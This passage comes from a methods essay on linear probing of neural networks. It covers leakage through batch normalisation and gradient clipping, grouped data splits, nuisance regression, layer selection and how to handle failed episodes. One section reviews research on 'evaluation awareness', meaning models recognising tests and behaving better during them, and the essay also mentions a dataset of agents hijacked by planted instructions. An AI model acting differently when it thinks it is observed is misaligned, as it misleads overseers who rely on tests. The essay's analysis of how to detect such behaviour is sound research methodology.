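Many networks contain batch normalisation layers, which subtract a mean from the activations and divide by a standard deviation. In training mode, these layers use the mean and variance of the current batch and also update a stored running average. In evaluation mode, they use the stored values. Passing the probe's data through the system in training mode therefore changes the system even if no gradients are computed. If each update takes 0.9 times the old average plus 0.1 times the new batch's value, as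 is typical, ten batches of the probe's data will account for 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent, of the stored average. So the researcher has to switch the system to evaluation mode as well as freeze its weights.

Stored batch-normalisation statistics can strongly affect evaluation results. Singh (2026), in *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result*, retrained LeWorldModel, a network that learns to predict what happens next in a simple two-room world. On the same held-out data, one version had a prediction loss of 4.60 in evaluation mode and 0.015 in training mode. Recomputing the stored statistics, without changing any weights, reduced the evaluation loss to 0.0086 and raised the representation's effective rank (roughly the number of independent directions it uses) from 16.5 to 67.8. The statistics had become outdated during ordinary training, without a probe, but a probe's data could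 distort them in the same way. Das and colleagues' image encoder had no batch normalisation, so their study doesn't have this problem.

Joint gradient clipping can let a probe affect the system's training even with a stop-gradient in place. To keep training stable, programmers often replace any gradient g longer than a limit c with g × c/‖g‖. When one optimiser handles the system and the probe together, ‖g‖ usually covers both sets of weights. Suppose the system's gradient has size 3, the probe's has size 4 and the limit is 1. The two gradients are at right angles because they concern different weights, so their joint size is √(3² + 4²) = 5, and clipping multiplies both by 1/5. This reduces the system's gradient from 3 to 0.6. Without the probe, clipping would have reduced it only to 1, so the probe has made the system's clipped gradient 40 per cent smaller.

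A clipping limit of 1 is realistic, since LeWorldModel uses it. The effect also varies over time, because the probe's gradient usually shrinks as the probe improves. Clipping doesn't steer the agent towards the probed property, so it is unlikely to explain a high score by itself. But it means the researcher is probing a different agent from the one that would have existed without the probe. Clipping the probe's and the agent's gradients separately solves the problem.

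### Training the probe alongside the system or afterwards

A probe that trains alongside the system has to follow a representation that keeps changing. In the one-weight example, the best weight for the probe is 1/w. With the stop-gradient in place, that weight is 5 at the start and 5.6 after one step, and it keeps growing as w shrinks. Because the probe learns from earlier representations, it is always somewhat out of date, and it may score lower than a new probe trained on the frozen system even though the information is just as easy to extract.

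For image models, a probe trained alongside the model usually scores about the same as one trained afterwards. *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* (2020) and *Self-Supervised Learning Through Efference Copies* (2022) both report similar results for the two. *On the duality between contrastive and non-contrastive self-supervised learning* (2022) compares them at five sizes of one model. The accuracy of the probe trained alongside ranged from 65.01 to 68.13 per cent, and the one trained afterwards was within 0.12 points at every size. One likely reason is that the learning rate for these models falls almost to zero, so the representation hardly changes towards the end of training.

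Small differences between probes trained alongside the system and probes trained afterwards can still change how methods rank. *Beyond Pairwise Correlations* (2024) compares nine training methods on a set of images from 100 categories and concludes that the two kinds of probe agree within the margin of error. The largest gap was 0.82 points. But VICReg ranked second with probes trained alongside (79.56 per cent) and fourth with probes trained afterwards (79.28 per cent). A probe trained alongside can show roughly how well a method works, but it can't show reliably which of two methods with similar scores is better.

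Singh found a more serious discrepancy between probes run during training and probes run afterwards. During training, probes for the position of LeWorldModel's agent had an R² of at least 0.992 for one version of the model and at most 0.953 for another. When Singh probed both finished versions on the same 4,000 frames, the gap shrank to 0.0006. Singh attributes the original gap to the small samples used for the earlier probes. However, Singh had also repaired the normalisation statistics before the second comparison, so the faulty statistics may have caused part of the gap.

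Das and colleagues trained their decoder alongside agents that were still learning. The decoder's scores may therefore be somewhat too low, especially for agents whose memories changed quickly. This could hardly explain the difference between 4 and 72 per cent, but it makes the smaller differences in the table less certain. Training a new decoder on the final, frozen agents would have removed this uncertainty.

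The safest procedure is to finish training the system, store its representations and train a new probe on the stored vectors. The probe then cannot affect the system through the gradient, the reward, the normalisation statistics or the clipping. A probe trained alongside the system is still useful for following how a property develops, if the researcher checks that the probe does not affect the system.

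### Checking for leakage

The quickest check is to compute the probe's loss on one batch, backpropagate that loss alone, and look at the gradients at the point where the representation leaves the system and on each of the system's weights. These should all be exactly zero, while the probe's weights should have non-zero gradients. The researcher should then repeat the test without the stop-gradient. In the one-weight example, this would change the gradient on w from 0 to −0.8. If the system's gradients are still zero, the researcher is measuring gradients in the wrong place.

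A more thorough check is to train the system twice from the same random seed, once with the probe and once without. After a few thousand steps, the system's weights and stored statistics should match exactly. This check detects joint clipping, shared normalisation statistics and rewards that depend on the probe, as long as they affect the system within those steps.

Twin runs can also differ for harmless reasons. Setting up the probe uses random numbers, which may change the order of the system's training data, so the probe needs its own random number generator. Some graphics processors add numbers in an order that varies between runs, which produces tiny differences that grow during training. If the software has no setting to prevent this, the researcher can run the system twice without the probe to measure how much identical runs differ.

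Readers also benefit when a study states which losses train which parts of the system. *Learning Task-Sufficient World Models by Synergizing Agentic Exploration and Structured Modeling* (2026) includes a table with a row for each module and a column for each group of losses, and each cell shows whether those losses update the module or leave it frozen. The paper also reports freezing all of the model's parameters before training any probes.

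None of these checks detects shared scenes or selection by probe score, because twin runs would use the same scenes and the selection happens after training. Readers therefore depend on the researchers to list the system's training scenes and to say how they chose the checkpoint, preferably by a rule they set before seeing any probe scores. Before each training run, Singh similarly published a statement of what every possible outcome would and would not show. One of Singh's predictions was wrong, and the written record made this impossible to explain away.

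## Splitting the data and removing shortcuts

Even a probe that cannot affect the system can get a meaningless score if its training and test data overlap. This happens easily because researchers often record many vectors from the same episode or document, and these vectors resemble each other.

### Neighbouring moments

Suppose a robot completes 100 episodes of 200 steps each, and a researcher records its memory vector at every step to find out whether it represents that a door is locked. The lock doesn't change during an episode. If the researcher randomly assigns 80 per cent of the 20,000 vectors to the training set, about 96 per cent of the test vectors will have at least one neighbour in the training set, from the step just before or after, that is nearly identical and has the same label.

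The probe can then succeed by recognising episodes. The robot's memory contains traces of the particular trip, such as the coordinates of the goal, and the probe only has to learn which trips took place in houses with a locked door. Even a linear probe can do this if the representation is large. In d dimensions, a flat boundary can divide d + 1 points into two groups in any way, provided the points don't all lie in one hyperplane. The blind agent's memory has 3,072 dimensions. If the vectors from each episode form a tight cluster, a linear probe on this memory could fit labels that a researcher chose by tossing a coin for each of 100 episodes. It would score close to 100 per cent on a random split and about 50 per cent on new episodes.

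A grouped split prevents this by keeping all the vectors from one episode on the same side of the split. For example, the researcher can use grouped five-fold cross-validation, which divides the 100 episodes into five sets of 20, trains on four sets, tests on the fifth, and repeats until each set has been the test set once.

The number of episodes also limits the precision of the score. If n vectors come in groups of m, and the probe's errors within a group have a correlation of ρ, the vectors carry about as much information as n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent ones. With ρ = 0.5, the robot's 20,000 vectors carry about as much information as 199 independent ones. Confidence intervals should therefore come from resampling whole episodes. Small test sets are common with robots. *Chameleon* (2026), which tests a memory for robot arms, correctly uses separate episodes for training and testing its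 probe, but has only 30 test cases for a shell game with three possible answers. Even if all 30 were independent, guessing would score 33 per cent on average, with a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points.

How much a random split inflates a probe's score depends on the data. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) uses sequences from random processes with hidden states. Its probes predict the probabilities that an ideal observer would assign to those states after reading the sequence so far. Across 240 combinations of model and process, the median R² was 0.986 with a random split, which places test positions among the training positions. It was 0.970 when the test positions came from a later stretch of the sequence and 0.976 when they came from new sequences. But for one setting of one process, the three figures were 0.88, 0.64 and 0.74. The random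 split hid a steady decline in R² as that process's parameter increased.

Leakage can also lower a score. *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026) describes a dataset that contains two versions of each example, with opposite labels. A random split often put one version in the training set and the other in the test set, so the probe mislabeled test examples that were near-copies of training examples. Its accuracy at one layer was 0.244, far below chance. Keeping both versions on the same side of the split raised accuracy to 0.56.

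The right group to split by is the largest unit to which the researcher wants the conclusion to extend. *AgentDrift* (2026), a dataset of AI agents hijacked by planted instructions, puts each run in only one of the training, validation and test sets, but every task template appears in all three, so the paper limits its claim to new runs, not new tasks. *MCAIR* (2026) instead keeps all runs of a task in the same set, because a probe might otherwise learn details of the task. Wijmans and colleagues went further by testing in new houses, which supports a claim about houses in general.

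### Slow drifts that match by accident

A grouped split requires several episodes. With only one long recording, training on one stretch and testing on another can fail even when the representation is unrelated to the label.

Harris (2020), in *Nonsense correlations in neuroscience*, simulated ten brain cells over 200 trials. Each cell's firing rate drifted slowly and shifted about twice per session. Harris generated a behavioural variable independently of the cells and used linear regression to predict it from them. The variable either alternated between 0 and 1 in blocks of 50 to 70 trials or drifted as the cells did. The table shows how often, in 1,000 simulated sessions, predictions from the cells beat predictions made without them.

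| Test data | Blocks of 0s and 1s | Drifting variable |
|---|---|---|
| Random trials | 100% | 100% |
| Continuous stretches | 54% | 92% |
| Only trials later than the training data | 1% | 61% |

Ten cells that each shift twice produce about 20 shifts, and some of these will fall close to a change of block. The coincidence then lasts for dozens of trials, long enough to appear in both the training and the test data. Real recordings have the same problem. The Transmitter's *Nonsense correlations and how to avoid them* describes a satirical demonstration by the neuroscientist Guido Meijer, in which 70 per cent of neurons in the mouse brain correlated with the price of a cryptocurrency.

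Harris defines a real correlation as one that holds across repetitions of the whole experiment. This is why testing on new episodes works: an accidental match in one episode won't recur in the next. When there are few recordings, Harris recommends comparing the score with scores on fake labels that drift as the real ones do:

- If the experimenter generated the labels by a random rule, such as a simulator that locks doors at random times, the same rule can generate new label sequences. The researcher retrains the probe on each one.
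- If the labels arose naturally, the researcher can pair each session's activations with the labels from another session. This requires at least five sessions, which allow 120 pairings.

If c of the B fake sequences score at least as well as the real one, the p-value is (1 + c)/(1 + B). Shuffling individual time points is not a valid substitute, because it destroys the drift and makes the fake labels too hard to predict. *Nonsense nonlinear correlations between independent random walks* (2026) uses this shuffling to measure how badly it fails.

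Swapping labels between sessions also reveals a problem that a grouped split misses. Suppose a robot's battery runs down in every episode while its memory keeps a rough count of steps. A probe could predict the battery level in new episodes from the count alone. It would do about as well with the labels from another episode, which would show that it was tracking only elapsed time.

### Choosing the layer

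Researchers often probe every layer and report the best one. If they choose the layer by its test score, that score is too high on average, for the same reason as when they choose the best of several checkpoints by test score.

*Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (2026) measures this bias for networks that process recordings of the brain's electrical activity. Across 36 combinations of model, benchmark and starting weights, choosing the layer on separate validation data instead of test data lowered the best score by 0.034 on average and by 0.191 in the worst case. In nine of the 36, an intermediate layer beat the output layer only when the layer was chosen on test data. In *Character Information in Language Models* (2026), which chooses among 12 layers and groups its data by word, the bias averaged only 0.001 to 0.019, depending on the task.

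Nested cross-validation avoids the bias by making the choice inside each training set. Di Cicco (2026), in *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, used it to study whether a language model's activations predict that its code will work. The model, Qwen3-4B, read 444 programming tasks. Di Cicco recorded one vector per task and layer at the end of the prompt, before the model wrote anything, and labelled it by whether the first attempt passed the task's tests. The procedure was:

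1. Set aside a random 20 per cent of the tasks.
2. Divide the other 80 per cent into five folds. For each of eight layers and five strengths of the penalty on large weights, train on four folds, score on the fifth and average over the five possible choices.
3. Take the best of these 40 combinations and retrain the probe on the whole 80 per cent.
4. Score it once on the tasks set aside.
5. Repeat with 50 different random splits and average the scores.

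The average AUROC was 0.881. The best layer varied across the 50 splits. Layer 30 was best in 16 of them and layer 29 in 13. Nested cross-validation therefore estimates how well the whole procedure works, including the choice of layer, and doesn't validate any one layer. Here the choice mattered little, since the eight layers' average validation scores were all between 0.873 and 0.878.

Di Cicco gives a 95 per cent interval of ±0.008, but the 50 splits reuse the same 444 tasks, so the interval mostly measures how much the result varies with the split. A standard approximation for AUROC, with 178 passes and 266 failures, gives an uncertainty of about ±0.035 from the sampling of tasks.

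Any other step that learns from the data, such as rescaling or selecting dimensions, should also be fitted only on the training folds. If the data have groups, both the inner and outer splits must keep each group whole, as they do in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026). Di Cicco could split at random because each task contributed only one vector.

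Nested cross-validation is unnecessary when there is a separate test set. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) uses ordinary cross-validation on the training data to pick one of 32 layers, so the choice can't bias the scores on the evaluation sets. But this works only if nobody revises the method after seeing those scores. *I tried a bunch of things* (2020) shows that seemingly harmless changes to an analysis can produce spurious results on random data, even with cross-validation. One of its recommendations is a "lock box", a set of data that nobody uses until the analysis is final.

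### Removing prompt length

A correct split doesn't remove shortcuts, because a shortcut usually works just as well on the test data. Di Cicco's probe could have been detecting long prompts, which might describe harder tasks. A classifier given only the number of tokens in the prompt had an AUROC of 0.657.

Prompt length is a nuisance here, meaning a feature other than the property of interest that might affect the representation. Di Cicco removed its linear effect by residualization. For each entry hⱼ of the vector, a regression on the training tasks finds the best line

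hⱼ = aⱼ + bⱼz + rⱼ,

where z is the prompt's length and rⱼ is the residual, the part that the line doesn't explain. The probe then trains on the residuals. The same aⱼ and bⱼ serve for the test tasks, so no information from them enters the regression.

The probe's AUROC on the residuals was 0.842, only 0.039 lower than before. The residuals could still encode length non-linearly, for instance in a unit that switches on above 500 tokens. But Di Cicco also trained three kinds of non-linear model on length alone, and none had an AUROC above 0.657. So length can't explain most of the result, however the activations encode it. The probe may still be using other shortcuts, such as task difficulty.

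Residualization has a limit that depends on how closely the nuisance follows the label. Let R²ₙ be the share of the label's variation that a linear regression on the nuisance explains. The residuals are uncorrelated with the nuisance, so they can only help to predict the rest of the label. On the data used for the regression, a linear prediction from the residuals therefore satisfies

R² ≤ 1 − R²ₙ.

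For Di Cicco's prompt lengths, R²ₙ is probably about 0.07 (assuming a normal distribution in each group), which leaves plenty for the probe to find. If the nuisance completely determines the label, R²ₙ is 1 and the probe must fail, even if the representation contains the property the researcher is looking for.

### When the dataset is the label

Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) ran into this limit in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*. They asked whether Qwen3-14B represents three kinds of reasoning differently: deduction (drawing necessary conclusions from rules), induction (generalising from cases) and abduction (finding the best explanation). They used 250 tasks of each kind and took each kind from a single dataset, with deductive tasks from LogiQA 2.0, inductive tasks from ARC-Challenge and abductive tasks from αNLI. Linear probes identified the kind of reasoning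 with 100 per cent accuracy at layer 32.

Sahoo and colleagues then regressed the activations on the source dataset, the number of answer options and the length of the model's response. Probes on the residuals scored about 33.5 per cent, against 33.3 per cent for chance. They conclude that format explains the entire separation.

The drop to chance was almost guaranteed. Take a single activation with these values:

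| Dataset and kind of reasoning | Activations | Average | After subtracting the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| LogiQA 2.0, deductive | 4, 6 | 5 | −1, 1 |
| ARC-Challenge, inductive | 10, 12 | 11 | −1, 1 |
| αNLI, abductive | 16, 18 | 17 | −1, 1 |

Regressing on the source dataset subtracts each dataset's average. The original values separate the three groups perfectly, but the residuals are identical. This would happen whether the activation responded to the layout of the question or to the kind of reasoning it required. In general, once every group has the same average, a linear probe trained by cross-entropy does best with all its weights at zero, so it ignores the activations. (Sahoo and colleagues used a form of regression that shrinks its coefficients slightly, so their averages would be nearly equal.)

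Their other comparisons of probes can't separate format from reasoning either. A probe for the source dataset also scored 100 per cent, but its labels divided the tasks in exactly the same way. When they kept only LogiQA and ARC, which both offer four answers, the probe was still almost perfect. The number of options therefore can't be the only explanation, but the two datasets still differ in vocabulary and subject as well as in the intended kind of reasoning.

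Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that their regression may have removed genuine signal, and suggest regressing out only the number of options and the response length. That would still erase the average difference between abductive tasks and the other two types, because abductive tasks always have two options and the others always have four.

They also compared the model's written reasoning with a description of each kind of reasoning, and the closest description matched the intended kind in 42.5 per cent of cases. This is weak evidence that the model reasons in much the same way throughout, and its strength depends on how well the descriptions capture each kind. The study shows that 100 per cent accuracy is no evidence that a model represents kinds of reasoning when each label comes from its own dataset, but it leaves open whether Qwen3-14B represents them.

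### Crossing format with context

To tell whether a probe detects format or content, researchers need examples that have one without the other. Research on evaluation awareness, meaning whether a model represents that it is being tested, shows how much difference such examples make. Evaluation awareness matters for safety because a model that recognises a test might behave better during it than in ordinary use.

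In *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) looked for this distinction in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. Each probe is a direction, computed as the difference between the average activation for answers or contexts that indicate testing and the average for those that indicate deployment (ordinary use). They built probes from six training sets and scored them on prompts labelled as testing or deployment. The best of the 80 layers for each training set gave AUROCs from 0.642 to 0.829, but they chose those layers using the same prompts that produced the scores.

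Prompt format also correlated with the labels, because the testing prompts were multiple-choice questions and the deployment prompts were real user requests. Nguyen and colleagues compared one probe (AUROC 0.816) with classifiers that used only prompt length (0.584) or the number of special characters (0.598). These baselines rule out two simple shortcuts, but the probe could still have relied on other features of the multiple-choice layout.

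*Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) used a crossed design, which includes every combination of the property and the nuisance. Each prompt came from an evaluation or deployment context and had a benchmark or casual format. A language model produced the missing combination by rewriting user requests as benchmark questions. Devbunova then trained two linear probes on activations from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The standard probe was trained only on benchmark questions and casual user requests, as is usual in such studies, while the crossed probe was trained on all four combinations. The last two columns give the percentage of prompts that each probe classified as evaluation at layer 24.

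| Prompts | Context | Format | Standard probe | Crossed probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions from MMLU, ARC and GSM8K | Evaluation | Benchmark | 98.8 | 98.5 |
| First turns from MuTual, a dialogue benchmark | Evaluation | Casual | 0.0 | 100.0 |
| User requests from ShareGPT | Deployment | Casual | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| ShareGPT requests rewritten as benchmark questions | Deployment | Benchmark | 94.5 | 7.2 |

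The standard probe had learned to detect the benchmark format. Rewriting ordinary user requests as benchmark questions raised the share it classified as evaluation from 0 to 94.5 per cent. Rewriting them in a formal academic tone without the benchmark layout had almost no effect, so the probe was responding more to structure than to style.

Length can't explain the standard probe's success on its training contrast. The benchmark questions had a median of 248 characters and the user requests 113, so Devbunova divided the lengths into 30 ranges and drew equal numbers from both sources in each range. Devbunova also removed answers that the rewriting model had added to some of the rewrites. Before they were removed, the standard probe classified only 55 to 70 per cent of the multiple-choice rewrites as evaluation.

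Devbunova concludes that the crossed probe learned the context, but its results are harder to interpret because each combination still had its own source or rewriting process. The probe could have learned to recognise benchmarks and MuTual dialogues as one class and ShareGPT requests, with or without rewriting, as the other. The perfect score on MuTual makes this more likely, since the first line of an everyday conversation contains little to suggest a test. Both probes also classified every prompt from two safety benchmarks, AdvBench and HarmBench, as deployment, so whatever the crossed probe learned did not extend to these evaluation prompts.

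A better test would use several sources in each combination and reserve some sources entirely for testing. It would also keep each user request and its rewrite on the same side of the split, which an ordinary 80/20 split like Devbunova's doesn't ensure.

### The wording of the contrast

Another way to control content is to keep the task text identical and vary the instructions around it. In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) wrote six framings that present a task as an evaluation and six that present it as ordinary use. Noël paired each evaluation framing with each ordinary-use framing and computed a direction from each of the 36 contrasts.

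If the directions represented a single concept of being tested, they should have been nearly parallel. Two directions from the same pair of framings but different tasks had a cosine of 0.9995, where 1 means parallel and 0 means perpendicular. Directions from different pairs of framings had a cosine of 0.3749, an angle of about 68 degrees. So the directions depended heavily on the wording and hardly at all on the tasks.

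The choice of wording could also reverse a conclusion. Across four sizes of Qwen2.5, the correlation between model size and evaluation-awareness score ranged from −0.988 to 0.939 depending on the contrast, and was positive for 21 contrasts and negative for 15. Two published studies had disagreed about whether the score rises or falls with size, and both results fall within this range. Four models is a small sample, but Noël also found both positive and negative correlations in two other model families.

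Testing more items doesn't solve this problem. Noël describes the reliability of a comparison between models by

Eρ² = σ²ₘ / (σ²ₘ + σ²ₘw/k + σ²ₘᵢ/n + σ²ᵣ/(kn)),

where k is the number of contrasts and n the number of sets of test items. The numerator σ²ₘ is the variance due to real differences between models. The other terms measure how far the differences between models depend on the contrast (σ²ₘw), on the items (σ²ₘᵢ) and on everything else (σ²ᵣ). A value of 1 would mean that the scores reflect only differences between the models. With one contrast and one set of items, Noël estimated 0.018. Unlimited items would raise this to only 0.021, but unlimited contrasts would raise it to 0.541. If models differ as much as published scores imply, about nine contrasts would be enough to reach 0.80, a conventional standard.

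Noël used the same prompts for scoring as Nguyen and colleagues, and words alone separated the two classes almost perfectly. The experiment therefore shows how unreliable these scores are, but not whether any of the models represents being tested.

### Dealing with nuisances

These cases suggest an order of work, most of which comes before anyone trains a probe:

1. **List the nuisances.** Likely ones are the source of each item, its length, format, topic and wording, whether a person or a model wrote it, and its position in the episode. Tabulate each against the label. A nuisance that takes different values in every class, like the source datasets of Sahoo and colleagues, calls for new data.
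2. **Match what can be matched.** Draw all classes from the same source, and equalise simple quantities such as length within narrow ranges.
3. **Cross what has to vary.** Include each format with each label, use several wordings, and test on sources and wordings that the probe never trained on.
4. **Regress out only what still varies independently of the label.** Each class should contain a similar range of values of the nuisance. Fit the regression on the training folds, and report the score before and after it as well as the score from the nuisance alone.

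*Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026) gives a useful standard for matching. Braun uses probes to detect contamination, which occurs when a model is trained on questions from a benchmark later used to test it. The method needs a comparison set of questions the model has not seen. Braun requires that, if there were no contamination, someone who saw only the text could do no better than chance at telling which set a question came from. Randomly choosing which questions go into the training data guarantees this. Comparison questions written after the model's training, or taken from another website, usually don't meet the standard.

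Statistical corrections for imperfect matching can introduce errors. Braun subtracted an estimate of how much surface differences contributed to the probe's accuracy at each layer. When Braun re-estimated this correction on different random splits, the correction varied 1.30 to 1.56 times as much as the distribution used to judge significance. Accounting for this variation raised the p-value of the study's only significant result from 0.0075 to 0.0745.

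## Episodes in which the system fails

Even after splitting the data correctly, researchers have to decide whether a probe's average score should include episodes in which the system fails, such as when an agent gets lost or a language model gives a wrong answer. This decision can shift the score by several points. When two systems fail at different rates, it can also change which of them appears to have the better representation.

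### What a failure does to the probe's task

When a system fails, whether the probe's task is undefined can depend on how the researchers frame their question. The blind-agent study dropped 50 episodes in which the first agent never reached the target. Wijmans and colleagues call the second agent's task "necessarily undefined" in these episodes. That is right for their question, which was how useful the memory of a completed trip is. But an agent that fails still has a memory, and the target still exists. They could have put a second agent at the start with that memory and measured how useful the memory of any attempt is.

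Other failures leave the task intact but put the system in unusual states. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) probed an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small grid. For each square, their linear probes predicted which way the agent would next push a box off that square, if at all. The labels come from the agent's later moves, so they exist whether or not the agent solves the puzzle. However, a wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable, and the agent then acts in positions that never occur on the way to a solution.

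Dropping the unsolved puzzles would weaken a study that probes a puzzle-solving agent for its future moves. Only the agent's failures can show whether a probe decodes what this agent will do or what a good player would do, because in a solved puzzle the agent's moves always add up to a correct solution.

Researchers who keep the failures need to weight them carefully, because failed episodes often last longer. Suppose a robot succeeds in 95 episodes of 200 steps and times out in 5 episodes of 2,000 steps. If the researcher records a vector at every step, 10,000 of the 29,000 vectors, or 34 per cent, come from the 5 failures. Averaging the vectors within each episode first reduces the failures' weight to 5 per cent, their share of the episodes.

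Finally, the system may never have observed the information the probe is meant to decode. A robot that gets stuck in the hall can't have a record of the kitchen, and the same problem arises with Das and colleagues' questions when the agent hasn't seen the object. Suppose one agent sees 60 per cent of the objects in a room, and a probe correctly predicts the colour of 90 per cent of those it saw and 10 per cent of the rest. Its overall accuracy is 58 per cent. Suppose another agent sees 90 per cent of the objects, and the probe is right about 60 per cent of those it saw and 10 per cent of the rest, for an overall accuracy of 55 per cent. These scores are almost equal, but the first agent explores badly and remembers well, while the second does the reverse. A simulator can log which objects came into view, so it is easy to score the probe separately on seen and unseen objects.

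| Effect of the failure | Excluding these cases measures | Scoring them as zero measures | Reporting them separately shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| The probe's task is undefined | The probe's score after successful attempts | A mixture of the probe's score and the system's success rate | How many cases have no score, and how they differ from the rest |
| The task is defined, but the system is in unusual states | Decodability when the system does well | Less than the true decodability, since the probe could have earned a real score | Whether the property stays decodable when the system does badly |
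| The system never met the information | What the system retains of what it met | A mixture of exploration and memory | How well the probe guesses from general regularities |

### The 50 dropped episodes

The first blind agent's SPL of 62.9 and the second agent's 85.0 cover different sets of episodes. The corrected figures that follow are calculated from the averages Wijmans and colleagues published, and don't appear in their paper.

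Since failures count as zero, all of the first agent's score comes from the 958 episodes, out of 1,008, that it completed. Its average over those episodes is therefore

62.9 × 1,008 / 958 ≈ 66.2.

When both averages cover the same episodes, the gap between the agents shrinks from 22.1 points to about 18.8.

It is also possible to keep all 1,008 episodes and ask what the second agent could have scored in the missing 50 if it had started with the lost agent's memory. An SPL can't be lower than 0 or higher than 100, so the second agent's average would have been between

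85.0 × 958 / 1,008 ≈ 80.8

and

(85.0 × 958 + 100 × 50) / 1,008 ≈ 85.7.

The exclusion makes the gap look larger but can't have created it, because even at the lower limit the second agent is 17.9 points ahead of the first.

The exclusion also explains part of the nine-point lead that second agents without any useful memory had over the first agent. Their lead over the first agent's score on the completed episodes, 66.2, is only about six points. Those six points may come from their separate training run, or from their starting direction, which might give information about how to approach the target.

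The comparison among the second agents is fairer, because all three groups ran on the same 958 episodes. Episodes were dropped based on the first agent's result, before any second agent had moved, so no group could gain by losing its hardest episodes. The 13-point advantage of the trained memory is therefore a sound estimate for completed trips.

That advantage might not extend to the 50 missing episodes. If the difference between the groups were −100 in all of them, the overall advantage in SPL would be 7.4 points, and if it were +100, it would be 17.3. By the same calculation, the trained memory's 4-point advantage in success rate could be anywhere from −1.2 to 8.8. The lower extremes are very unlikely, because every agent with the trained memory would have to fail in all 50 episodes while every comparison agent succeeded. Still, the trained memory would have the higher SPL whatever happened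 in the missing episodes, but it might not have the higher success rate.

### When exclusion reverses a ranking

Exclusion is much more dangerous when each system determines its own exclusions. Take 1,000 episodes, of which 600 are easy, 350 are hard and 50 are beyond either of two agents. Agent A completes the easy and the hard ones, a success rate of 95 per cent. Agent B completes only the easy ones, a rate of 60 per cent. Researchers hand each agent's final memory to a second agent, but only after the agent's own successes. These are the (invented) SPL scores:

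| Source of the memory | Easy episodes | Hard episodes | Average over own successes | Average with failures as zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 90 | 60 | 78.9 | 75.0 |
| Agent B | 85 | none | 85.0 | 51.0 |

In the episodes where both agents have a memory, A's is 5 points more useful. But B's average is 6 points higher, because B failed in the hard episodes and they aren't counted in its average.

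Scoring the failures as zero puts A ahead again, by 24 points, but this greatly exaggerates the difference between the memories. If B's memory had been exactly as useful as A's in the easy episodes, B's average would have risen only to 54, still 21 points behind A's. Most of the gap comes from how well the agents navigate, which the success rates already measure without a probe.

### Outcomes truncated by death

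Medical statisticians have studied this problem for decades. Rubin (2006), in *Causal Inference Through Potential Outcomes and Principal Stratification*, describes an invented trial of a drug. The outcome is the patients' quality of life after two years, and some of them die before then. Rubin divides the patients by what would happen to them with the drug and without it:

| Share of patients | Quality of life with the drug | Quality of life without it |
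|---|---|---|
| 20% | 900 | 700 |
| 40% | 600 | Dies |
| 20% | Dies | 800 |
| 20% | Dies | Dies |

Quality of life averages (20 × 900 + 40 × 600)/60 = 700 among survivors who took the drug and 750 among survivors who didn't. The drug therefore seems to lower quality of life by 50 points, but it adds 200 points for the patients who would survive with or without it. The two averages come from different kinds of patients, just as the averages of agents A and B come from different kinds of episodes.

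Rubin also objects to scoring the dead as zero. If the four groups were of equal size, the drug would cause no extra deaths overall and would help everyone who would survive with or without it. Yet the average effect would be (200 + 600 − 800 + 0)/4 = 0, so the drug would seem useless. Scoring death as zero is a value judgement about how death compares with poor health, and Rubin wants to keep such judgements separate from the facts.

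In these episodes, the outcome is undefined rather than missing. Zhang and Rubin (2003), in *Estimation of Causal Effects via Principal Stratification*, call such outcomes "truncated by death" because they have no hidden value. Liu, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Analysis of Broken Randomized Experiments by Principal Stratification*, likewise treat outcomes that death leaves undefined separately from outcomes that nobody measured. If a disk error destroys a robot's stored memory, the data are missing, and a researcher may reasonably try to estimate what the probe would have scored. If the robot never arrived, it had no memory of arriving, so there is nothing to estimate unless the researcher changes the question.

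Zero can still be the right score for the system itself, as in SPL, because its failure is a result. But giving zero to a second agent that never ran would imply that the memory was worthless.

### Shared episodes, replays and bounds

Simulated agents can attempt the same episodes, so the researcher can compare the probes on only the episodes that both agents completed. For agents A and B, this leaves the 600 easy episodes and correctly shows A leading by 5 points. However, the comparison excludes A's performance in the hard episodes. If the agents choose their actions partly at random, they may complete an episode on one run and fail it on the next, so the researcher should select episodes using several runs or fixed random seeds.

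This step is still necessary when two agents have equal success rates. If each completes 60 per cent of the episodes, the episodes that both complete may make up as little as 20 per cent of the total.

Replaying one agent's path through the other agent's network keeps more of the data. Wijmans and colleagues did this with their untrained network. Agent B's network could process the observations and actions from A's 950 successful trips, producing a final memory for each. A difference between the probes then couldn't come from where the agents went. But B's network would be processing trips that B would never have made, which may make its memory look worse than it is. Replaying B's trips through A's network as well would show how large this effect is.

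Sometimes neither method is available. Physical robots can't repeat an episode exactly, and a published study may give only separate averages. The researcher can then calculate bounds, the lowest and highest values the result could have. The simplest way is to fill in the worst and best possible scores for every missing case, as in the calculation with the 50 dropped episodes. With agents A and B, A's average over all 1,000 episodes lies between 75 and 80 and B's between 51 and 91. The difference could be anything from −16 to 29, so the bounds don't show which agent has the higher average. The width of each agent's range equals the share of missing cases times the length of the scale, so this approach works well when 5 per cent of cases are missing and badly when 40 per cent are.

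Lee (2008) faced this difficulty in *Training, Wages, and Sample Selection* when estimating how Job Corps, an American job-training programme, affected wages. A randomised trial had compared eligible applicants with a control group, but only people with jobs have wages, and over 40 per cent had no job in week 208. Worst-case bounds put the programme's effect on the logarithm of wages between −0.75 and 0.80.

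Lee narrowed the bounds by assuming that the programme could affect employment in only one direction, so that it never got some people into work while keeping others out. The corresponding assumption for the agents is that A completes every episode that B would complete. The episodes each agent attempts must also be random samples from the same pool. If s is an agent's success rate, the share of A's successes that B would have failed is

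p = (s_A − s_B) / s_A = (0.95 − 0.60) / 0.95 ≈ 0.37.

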